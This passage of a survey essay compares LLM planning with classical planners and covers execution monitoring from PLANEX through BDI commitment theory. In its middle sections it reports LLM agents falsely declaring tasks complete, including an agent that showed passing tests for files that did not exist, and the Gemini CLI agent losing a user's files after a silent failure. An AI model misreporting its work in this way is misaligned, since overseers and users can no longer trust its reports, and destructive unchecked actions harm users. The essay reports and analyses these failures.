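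Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, found the same pattern in five domains from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planners on shared tasks. One was Rovers, in which planetary rovers collect samples and transmit data. A program can quickly find a plan in these domains by handling one subgoal at a time, and only the shortest plan is hard to find. But Airport, which models aircraft moving along taxiways, is a worst case because planning there is PSPACE-complete, and even the shortest plan for some tasks is too long to write down in a reasonable time.

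So complexity theory gives no reason why five blocks should defeat an LLM.

### "LLMs can't plan"

LLMs in 2022 and 2023 usually failed to produce valid plans for rearranging five blocks. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests that includes 600 tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they described the tasks to GPT-4 in ordinary English, without worked examples, and it solved 210 of the 600.

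The researchers then changed only the names of the actions and facts. In one version, "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty became "harmony". In another, random strings replaced the names. The correct plans stayed the same apart from the names, and a classical planner does equally well on all versions. GPT-4 solved one task with the misleading names and none with the random ones. In other runs, in *PlanBench*, it solved slightly more, 26 and 12 out of 600. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes with the ordinary names came more from matching patterns than from reasoning.

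This was a fair inference for GPT-4, because a program that works from preconditions and effects doesn't need to know what "unstack" means. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Kambhampati's group also argued more generally in 2024 that LLMs can't produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal model of the world, though they can help other programs to plan.

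Later in 2024 the group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the 600 tasks with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random ones. In a test with misleading names described in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1 took an average of 82 seconds per task and solved 41.6%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every task in about a quarter of a second each. That paper classed o1 as a "large reasoning model" and kept the negative verdict for ordinary LLMs. The distinction is defensible, but the verdict then has little bearing on today's agents, since the leading ones run on reasoning models.

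Progress over the following year was uneven. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 older competition tasks, and the best two solved 63.4%. The models did well at stacking blocks and operating lifts, but poorly at mixing drinks with a limited set of glasses and shakers, where each step restricts what the robot can do next.

### Frontier models against competition planners

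The most thorough comparison so far is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks were much larger than those in *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks and some plans longer than 1,000 steps.

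Each model received the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Of these planners, Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition, performed best. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

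| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, respecting allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
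| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Two other classical planners also solved many of the tasks: DecStar solved 227 and LAMA solved 204. Among the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none with either.

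Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. It is fairer to call the two roughly level, which is still a huge improvement on GPT-4.1. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, which suggests that luck alone can move a score by several tasks. The classical planners also have different strengths, so running all three on every task would have solved at least 253, more than any single model did.

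The classical planners kept a clear lead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, and a small one in Transport. Computational complexity can't be the whole explanation, since Helmert showed that some plan is easy to find in Rovers. Length probably matters, because one wrong action can invalidate a plan of a thousand steps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planners in Blocksworld, where plans are equally long. Corrêa and colleagues observe that LLMs do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, and coordinating up to 29 rovers involves less repetition. In Sokoban, a robot can push a box but not pull it back, so an early mistake may be impossible to correct.

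Random names no longer cause a collapse, but with them GPT-5 still solves about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. The researchers also checked Gemini's written reasoning for signs that it was recalling familiar domains. Even with random names, it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. For example, it inferred that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. If its results depended on recall, renaming should have lost it more tasks in the four domains it never recognised. It lost seven tasks in each group, so recognition doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

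The difference in computing resources is much larger. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. A classical planner is usually the sensible choice for a company that already has a formal description of its problem.

The missing guarantees also matter in practice. VAL can reject an invalid plan but can't produce a valid one, and a user can't infer from an LLM's failure to find a plan whether one exists. Goebel and Zips found that o1 sometimes declared a competition task unsolvable. By contrast, a complete classical planner that exhausts its search without finding a plan has proved that none exists.

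### Shortest plans, interleaved goals and weaker models

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, regardless of length, but they expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind report an apparent exception. They asked their company's Gemini 3 Pro to dig out blocks from many towers and stack them in a given order. The model found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 goal blocks and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks.

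That planner had only 60 seconds per task, and the tasks have a shortcut. When each tower contains at most one goal block, the shortest plan takes two actions for each block on top of a goal block, plus two for each goal block except the one at the base. For example, if three goal blocks have four, two and zero blocks on top of them, the plan takes 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. A short program written for this puzzle could produce the plan directly. General planners search a huge space of states because they aren't given the shortcut. Gemini wasn't given it either, but found it.

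When each tower contains two goal blocks, work on one can interfere with work on the other, which is a mild form of Sussman's difficulty. Such interference now lengthens Gemini 3 Pro's plans more often than it stops the model from reaching the goal. The model produced valid plans for about 58% of the tasks, the same as before, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

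The experiment is also relevant to the claim that LLMs have no internal model of the world. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) for each step of a shortest plan, and summaries of that reasoning list the blocks it must remove, in order. Gemini seems to work through the puzzle step by step, though the summaries are an incomplete record of what it computed.

Weaker models still show much of the older pattern. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, describe LLMs as unreliable planners, but they tested plans from only one, Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model. Its success rate on the same 40 block tasks fell from 67.5% to 40% when they replaced all the names. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about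 planning. Larger models, and models that reasoned at greater length, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better at judging whether a state can ever be reached or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. The same gap may not exist in models many times larger, but it is a reason not to treat "planning ability" as a single quantity.

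LLMs can also improve a classical planner instead of replacing it. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), LLMs wrote code to guide a planner's search. The planner solved 148 of 180 tasks with code from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working code in five of the six domains, so a model that plans well by itself isn't necessarily good at writing this code.

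### What the results overturn

The prediction that LLMs would be unable to plan held for the best models for about two years. Their later success doesn't contradict Bylander's theorem, because they succeeded on tasks where a good strategy exists and they could find it, and they still fail on many others. But the older literature was misleading about where LLM agents would struggle. Searching for a plan was a central obstacle for symbolic programs, but it seldom is for an agent built on a frontier model, at least on tasks of ordinary length.

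These tests also gave the model a complete and correct description of every action, and nothing changed while it planned. An agent that repairs software has no such description and discovers some preconditions only when a command fails. It could almost certainly find a dozen-step plan if it knew the facts, so if it fails at a job of that length, it probably had the facts wrong when it planned, or they changed before it acted.

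## Why do plans fail in execution, and do LLM agents check?

A valid plan can still fail during execution for three reasons. The world may change, for example when a colleague renames a file that the next command needs. An action may not have its intended effect, because a robot's wheels slip or a disk is full. Or the planner's model of the world may have been incomplete, for example because a tool's description didn't mention that the tool requires a login. An agent can't detect these problems from the plan alone, because the plan lists actions and contains no observations.

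Soon after STRIPS, researchers at SRI built a way for Shakey to handle plans that failed in execution. Over the next two decades, researchers disagreed about how much an agent should check, and some doubted that it should follow a plan at all. In tests from 2026, LLM agents often acted on a command's output, or on what they had written earlier, when checking the actual state would have shown that something was wrong. They did this even though they seem well placed to catch failures, since the loop returns the output of every command to the model.

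### Triangle tables

In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described PLANEX, a separate program that executed the plans STRIPS made. PLANEX stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which lists the conditions each step needs and where each condition comes from. Suppose the plan is to create a folder named "archive" and then move two files, a.txt and b.txt, into it.

| | True at the start | From creating the folder | From moving a.txt | From moving b.txt |
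|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the folder needs | the name "archive" is free | | | |
| Moving a.txt needs | a.txt is in the old folder | archive is a folder | | |
| Moving b.txt needs | b.txt is in the old folder | archive is a folder | | |
| The goal needs | | | a.txt is in archive | b.txt is in archive |

The conditions that must be true before a step are listed in that step's row and all the rows below it, but only in the columns for the start and for earlier steps. The other columns hold conditions that the rest of the plan will bring about.

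| Before this step | PLANEX would check that |
|---|---|
| Create the folder | the name "archive" is free, and a.txt and b.txt are in the old folder |
| Move a.txt | archive is a folder, and a.txt and b.txt are in the old folder |
| Move b.txt | archive is a folder, a.txt is in it, and b.txt is in the old folder |
| Stop | a.txt and b.txt are in archive |

Each set of conditions (a *kernel*) covers the whole remaining plan. Moving a.txt doesn't require b.txt, but the rest of the plan does, so PLANEX would detect a missing b.txt before moving a.txt.

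After each action, PLANEX checked the kernels from last to first and ran the step for the first one that held. If somebody had already created the folder, it would go straight to moving a.txt. If its attempt to create the folder had failed, only the kernel in the top row would hold, and it would try again. If no kernel held, it would call STRIPS for a new plan. This rule could repeat an action that would never succeed, so a practical executor also needs a limit on retries. The checks used Shakey's stored model of the world, so they were only as good as the sensing routines that updated it.

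Suppose the command to create the folder fails, nobody notices, and the commands to move files into it still run. On Linux, "mv a.txt archive" moves a.txt into archive if archive is a folder, but renames a.txt to "archive" if nothing has that name.

| Command | If the folder exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| mv a.txt archive | a.txt is in the folder | a file named "archive" holds the contents of a.txt |
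| mv b.txt archive | both files are in the folder | a file named "archive" holds the contents of b.txt, and the contents of a.txt are gone |

With the usual default settings, neither move produces an error message. A STRIPS description would list "archive is a folder" as a precondition, as if the move couldn't happen without it. The real command runs anyway and does something else, so an agent can't rely on errors to detect false preconditions. PLANEX would have stopped before the first move. Even a check just before the second move would have saved the data, because the contents of a.txt still existed then under the wrong name.

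### Repairing plans and deciding late

PLANEX could skip steps, repeat them or give up on the plan. SIPE, a planner that David Wilkins built at SRI in the 1980s, could also repair a plan. It stored the purpose of each step, so given an unexpected fact, it could work out which later steps the fact invalidated and leave the others unchanged. If a robot's tray went missing, SIPE could substitute another tray or add steps to fetch one. Another program or a person had to notice the missing tray and report it in SIPE's vocabulary.

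Repairing a plan often takes less work than making a new one. But Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that repair is no easier in the worst case, and that it can be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible.

Another approach was to decide less in advance. The Procedural Reasoning System, the early BDI program, chose a procedure for a subgoal only when it reached that subgoal, using its beliefs at the time. Between steps it took in new facts, and a fact such as a falling pressure reading could trigger a more urgent procedure.

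James Firby proposed *reactive action packages* (RAPs) in 1987. A RAP contains a test for whether a task is done and several methods for doing it, each with a note of when it applies. For the task "a.txt is in archive", the test checks whether the file is in the folder. The interpreter picks a method, runs it and repeats the test, and it drops the task only when the test passes or the methods run out. A command that finishes without an error doesn't count as success unless the test also passes, whereas the basic LLM agent loop has no such test.

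### Is a plan a program?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, thought the trouble lay in the idea that a plan controls action. She filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and inferred the users' progress from the few things it could sense, such as button presses. When people misunderstood an instruction, their actions could still match the plan, so the system went on to instructions that made no sense to them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman compared a plan to a canoeist's thoughts before running some rapids. The canoeist can sensibly decide beforehand to keep left of a certain rock, but in the water must respond to the current, and the plan helps by getting the canoe into a good position to do that.

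Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar point with Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. The program had no plan and no full model of the board. At each moment it picked out a few things that mattered, such as the bee it was chasing. Agre and Chapman later objected to treating a plan as a program to be run mechanically. They thought plans were more like directions from a friend, which help only someone who can interpret them on the spot.

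Marcel Schoppers went further in the same direction but kept the goal explicit. His *universal plans* (1987) specified in advance what to do in every situation that could arise. If an action failed or someone moved a block, the robot would look up what to do in the new situation, so it needed no separate program to monitor execution.

Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that such plans are far too large. With 20 true-or-false facts there are 2²⁰ situations, or about a million. If the robot can choose between two actions in each, there are 2 to the power of a million possible universal plans, and specifying one takes about a million bits. With 100 facts it takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, more than any computer could store. No encoding can shorten more than a tiny fraction of these plans.

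Schoppers and Chapman answered that the useful plans may well belong to that tiny fraction, because real tasks are full of regularities and one rule can cover a huge number of situations. Chapman then wrote a small reactive program for a puzzle that Ginsberg had offered as a hard case, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Ginsberg's arithmetic is right for arbitrary plans, but the dispute is about how regular the tasks are, which counting plans can't settle.

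Bryson's later paper *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* tested the claim that an agent must attend to everything at once. It used a simulated world where a small animal has to find food, avoid predators, sleep in its den and mate. The best earlier program weighed all these needs continuously. Bryson's program, Edmund, worked on one need at a time, with only a small set of top-level checks running for emergencies, and did better. Its plans closely resembled triangle tables. Each listed steps in order of priority, usually with a test for the goal at the top, and Edmund took the highest step whose conditions held, without assuming that its previous action had worked.

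LLM agents partly resemble each of these designs. They read a plan as text and interpret it, much as Agre and Chapman recommended. They also choose actions one at a time, as an agent following a universal plan does, and their billions of trained weights provide the kind of compression that Ginsberg doubted would be available. But an LLM agent chooses its next action based on a log of what it has done and seen, whereas Schoppers's robot used the current state of the world. Unless the LLM agent checks that state again before acting, it has none of the protection that made reactive systems attractive.

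### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move everything in a folder on his Windows computer to a new one, and the files disappeared. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. Gupta's post is now offline, but Vanlightly read the transcript and describes what happened in *Remediation*. The command to create the new folder failed, and the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It then moved the files to the folder that didn't exist, listed the old folder, found no files there and declared this stage of the job complete.

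The agent did check the result, but inadequately. In STRIPS terms, it confirmed the delete list of the moves (the files had left the old folder) but not the add list (they had arrived in the new one). The old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or lost.

The first part of this story closely matches the archive example, but the second part is less certain. Gupta thought that each file had overwritten the previous one, but he said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Programmers disputed his explanation in a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another noted that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, but the agent's later listing showed no such file. The agent guessed afterwards that the folder command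 "likely failed silently". The accounts support the claims that the agent didn't check the first step and that the files were lost, but they don't establish where the files went.

Another programmer in the thread reported that Claude, while working through a to-do list, started on an item that was already ticked off, deleted the finished files and wrote new ones. PLANEX checked a plan from the end backwards, so it would have skipped a step whose result was already in place.

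### Do LLM agents look before they act?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often agents inspect the current state before they change it. They described 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden formal model. Three of the five task sets came from the planning literature, and the two new ones involved assigning traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds. In 1,200 of the 1,800 episodes, the LLM had to write a complete plan. In the other 600, it worked as an agent that could either query the state or act. One action with a false precondition ended the episode.

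The best setup solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it planned offline, but only 40% when it worked as an agent. The environment doesn't force this drop, because an agent could read the full task description, plan as the offline system does, and then execute the plan.

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions came after a fresh query of the state. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never made such a query, although its instructions advised it to do so when unsure. About two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended because the agent attempted an action whose preconditions were false.

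The offline planners saw only the initial description and still did better than the agents, so the agents' failure to check the state of the world can't fully explain their results. Only the agent's own actions changed these worlds, so an agent that tracked their effects perfectly would not have needed to query the state. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, much like the "bold" agents in the BDI literature.

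All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) were old and lacked extended reasoning. The rules were also harsher than in most real work, where an impossible command usually returns an error and the agent can try something else. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents tend to behave than of what they can now achieve.

One of its results will probably stay relevant longer. In some episodes, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it. The share of episodes that ended with an invalid action hardly changed (66% with the reviewer, 67% without), but the share that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15%. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't query the world, so it had no new information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues would prefer a separate validator that blocks invalid actions.

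The systems were even worse at recognising when no plan could work, doing so in 32 of the 360 episodes on impossible tasks (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. Reasoning models may do better, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview recognised only 27% of the impossible block-stacking tasks.

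### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Newer agents often write a plan before they start. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow these plans. Three open-weight models wrote plans for web, programming and simulated household tasks, and an ordinary agent loop then received each plan. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the identifiable steps in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark.

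Long plans fared worst. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one web benchmark, the share fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps. Part of that fall occurs because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that keeps to each step with 90% probability will keep to all of a ten-step plan only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Suchman would not have called every departure from a plan a failure, and a good agent should abandon a step that no longer makes sense. The measure can't separate sensible improvisation from drift. Still, there is some evidence that drift matters. When a program outside the model enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the programming tasks. The household figure probably overstates the benefit of enforcement, because the best method there tried several plans and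 kept the most promising run.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) assessed planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites. They tested three small models, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main bottleneck was execution, meaning the clicks and text entries needed to achieve each subgoal. This fits the evidence that finding a plan is no longer the usual obstacle.

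Their agent also had a modern version of SIPE's remedy. After each subgoal, an LLM judged whether the page showed the intended result. If repeated attempts failed, the agent either continued from the last successful subgoal or made a new plan. One round of replanning substantially improved task success. With GPT-5 nano, however, the revised plans matched human plans less well than the originals did. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from about 61% to 56% for plans in ordinary language. Replanning seems to have helped because the agent had by then learned something about the website, not because its plans became more like a person's.

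### When the receipt is wrong

A tool usually returns a short message after an action, such as "email sent". Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, call this a *receipt* and tested what happens when it is false. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stopped an agent just after it had changed an app's database. They then either kept the change or undid it, and showed a receipt reporting either success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, in 1,040 runs on 65 tasks. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

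| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

When the change was missing, a false report of success cut the completion rate by 17 points compared with a true report of failure. A false report of failure could make the agent repeat a step that had already succeeded, which would mean paying twice if the step were a payment. On tasks where the step added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

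However, these models at least sometimes checked the apps instead of relying on the receipt. When the receipt reported success, they repeated the request in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was there. The receipt was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the agents found in the apps. They did much better than the GPT-4o generation did in the planning tests, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

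The failure that PLANEX guarded against, building on an effect that never happened, therefore recurs in LLM agents. The AppWorld experiment is stronger evidence for this than the Gemini CLI incident, because the researchers changed the receipt and the database themselves. But the failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, so the two receipts differed in more than whether they were true. False receipts may also be uncommon in practice. Before the researchers interfered, all 72 database changes that AppWorld had reported as successful were in the database.

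A related experiment tested the effect of rewriting an agent's history to remove a mistake. In the benchmark AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools to find the right entry for each slot. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value and had another model continue. With the history intact, the new model got 50% of the next few slots right. Adding a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this to 66%. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place lowered it to 44%, even though the new model could read the correct value in that history. The wrong value was still in the grid, and the rewritten history showed that slot as finished. Compaction and other edits to an agent's history can do the same harm if they leave out a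 mistake that nobody has fixed.

### False reports of success

The 319 cases came from a larger set of untampered runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents declared the job done in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were correct that the value had been entered, so a check that the action had its expected effect would have passed every time. To catch these errors, an agent has to compare the result with what the task required, which is harder than confirming that a command worked.

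*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success when the environment shows otherwise. In simulated customer service where only the agent could change the records, 45–48% of failed runs ended in such a claim. In a telecoms setting where the customer could also act, the figure was 3%, perhaps because customers can tell the agent that their phone still doesn't work. Among coding agents on AppWorld that explicitly stated whether they had finished, the rate was 75.8%.

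Asking another LLM to judge the transcript helped very little. Advani scored judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run that is not a false success. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 on the customer service runs, even with the full task specification, and they reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. They tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95, but they need calibrating for each setting, and Advani recommends them only for deciding which runs to examine first. These results are also reason for some caution about the web-agent study, because it used an LLM to judge whether each subgoal was complete, although Aghzal and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand.

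An agent can instead check its work by reading the files or the database directly, but this works only if it reads the right copy. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, described a change to several files as complete and showed passing tests, but none of the new files existed on the disk. When challenged, the agent said it had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one. It may have made up that explanation too, and a fault in the tool's "Accept all" button could also explain the missing files. But if the explanation is right, the agent could have listed the folder before reporting success and still seen every file in place. The user found the problem by checking the disk from outside the tool.

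## When should an agent keep or drop a goal?

An agent can check the result of every action and still waste effort on a goal it should have dropped. It can also drop a goal too soon, or reconsider so often that it never finishes anything. From the late 1980s, researchers on BDI agents wrote explicit rules for when a program may give up a goal, and they ran simulations to measure how often an agent should reconsider. The basic LLM agent loop contains no such rule. In recent tests, LLM agents have lost track of a goal, reached a conclusion too early, or kept working on part of a request after the user had changed it.

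### Bratman's case for intentions

Michael Bratman, whose account of human planning gave BDI agents their vocabulary, started from the fact that people have limited time to think. Suppose you decide on Monday to take the nine o'clock train on Friday. You then have to work out how to get to the station. You also rule out conflicting options, such as a breakfast meeting on Friday, without comparing their merits. If you reconsidered which train to take every time something changed, you might never plan the trip to the station.

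An agent that could think instantly would have little use for such intentions, because it could work out the best action again at every moment. Any real agent has to settle some questions and leave them settled, so it will sometimes miss a better option. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a program design based on this idea, in which a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans unless they look important enough to override the filter.

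### Persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described commitment in logic by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition in full. In a shorter notation, an agent has p as a persistent goal when this holds:

G(p) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)) before ¬G(p)]

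G(p) means that the agent has the goal that p, which is false now, should become true later. B(p) means that the agent believes p, and □¬p means that p will never be true. "Q before R" means that R can't come about unless Q has come about first. For an agent that is trying to get a train ticket, the three parts amount to this:

- The agent has the goal of holding a ticket later.
- It believes that it doesn't hold one yet.
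- It won't give up the goal until it believes either that it has the ticket or that it never will.

An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having done the action right after believing one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing the action by accident.

Munindar Singh objected that the definition restricts when an agent may drop a goal but never requires the agent to pursue it. Cohen and Levesque had proved that a persistent goal always comes true if the agent never comes to believe it is impossible and is always right when it believes the goal has been achieved. Their proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever. The agent must therefore eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after believing, correctly, that the goal has been achieved. Singh applied this to the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest.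 The theorem implies that Kohl will get there, even if nobody does anything to bring it about and Kohl has never heard of the goal. Creel repaired the theory by replacing the assumption that agents eventually drop their goals and adding conditions on what an agent expects its actions to achieve.

### Three commitment strategies

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff treated intentions as basic instead of defining them in terms of beliefs and goals. This let a designer choose how firmly an agent holds to its intentions. The table applies their three commitment strategies to the agent buying a train ticket.

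| Strategy | The agent believes it has the ticket | The agent believes it can't get a ticket | The agent no longer wants the ticket, because the user cancelled the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | drops the intention | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | drops the intention | drops the intention | keeps trying |
| Open-minded | drops the intention | drops the intention | drops the intention |

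Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal corresponds to single-minded commitment, which Rao and Georgeff called "fanatical". Cohen and Levesque also allowed a weaker version that lets the agent drop the goal when a stated condition holds, such as the trip being cancelled. Single-minded commitment became the usual choice in theory, but programs didn't always implement it. AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, could drop a whole intention when one step failed, even if there was another way to reach the goal.

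Every strategy depends on the agent's beliefs, so even an open-minded agent will buy the ticket if news of the cancellation never reaches it.

### The Little Nell problem

An agent that follows the seemingly sensible rule of dropping an intention when the goal is going to come about anyway can fail badly if its belief about the goal depends on that intention. Drew McDermott showed this in 1982 with a story that *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason, 2016) retells. A villain has tied Nell to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley has time to save her and forms the intention to do so. Because he trusts his plans, he now believes that Nell will be safe. When he reviews his intentions, he drops the rescue as unnecessary, and the train kills her.

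Both halves of Dudley's reasoning are useful in other situations. If you intend to spend August in London, you have to believe you'll be there before you can book theatre tickets there or rule out an opera in San Francisco. If Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, and a friend then offers to bring some, Alex can reasonably drop the errand.

Andrew Haas suggested in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* die, which remains true after he has made his plan. Thomason objects that this gives agents far too many reasons. A share price might rise and might fall, so an investor would have reason both to buy and to sell. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, Dudley does save Nell, since he keeps the goal until he has achieved it or it has become impossible. But Thomason lists seven good grounds for dropping an intention, including a better opportunity and the loss of the original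 reason, and the definition allows only two. Thomason thinks such stubbornness may suit robots that take their goals from human commands, but not agents that form their own.

Thomason's own rule is that an agent should drop an intention if the goal would come about without the agent acting on any plan to achieve it. Alex can drop his intention because the friend's beer will arrive whatever he does, but Dudley should keep his because Nell dies unless he acts. The rule has to cover every plan because Dudley may know two routes to the tracks. He would take the second if he didn't take the first, but that is no reason to abandon the first. A program can approximate the rule by recording which of its predictions depend on its own intended actions and ignoring those predictions when it checks whether an intention is still needed.

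An LLM agent could make Dudley's mistake through its notes. It might write "the database will be backed up tonight" because it plans to run the backup, then later read that sentence and decide it doesn't need to run the backup. How often this happens is unknown.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers can use logic to specify when an agent may drop a goal, but not how often it should consider doing so. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld to study such questions. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets.

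Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld in which the agent scored by reaching holes before they vanished. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent carried out before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. They measured the share of available points that the agent collected.

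Both kinds of agent collected a smaller share as the world changed faster. When planning was slow, the bold agent did better because the cautious one spent its time replanning while holes disappeared. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, the cautious agent did better. A bold agent improved further if it also reconsidered whenever its target hole disappeared, so performance depended on what the agent watched for as well as how often it checked.

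In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld where the agent also had to manage fuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes by shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time units each for every combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

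The advantage of ignoring new options grew, peaked and then shrank as the world sped up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. In a very fast one, an agent that ignores an option may lose one of the few points it could have scored, and both agents score badly anyway. Kinny and Georgeff had found that caution could help when planning took little time. Pollack never found an advantage for caution, but varied only commitment and the rate of change, so the experiment doesn't cover that case.

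### How often should an agent reconsider?

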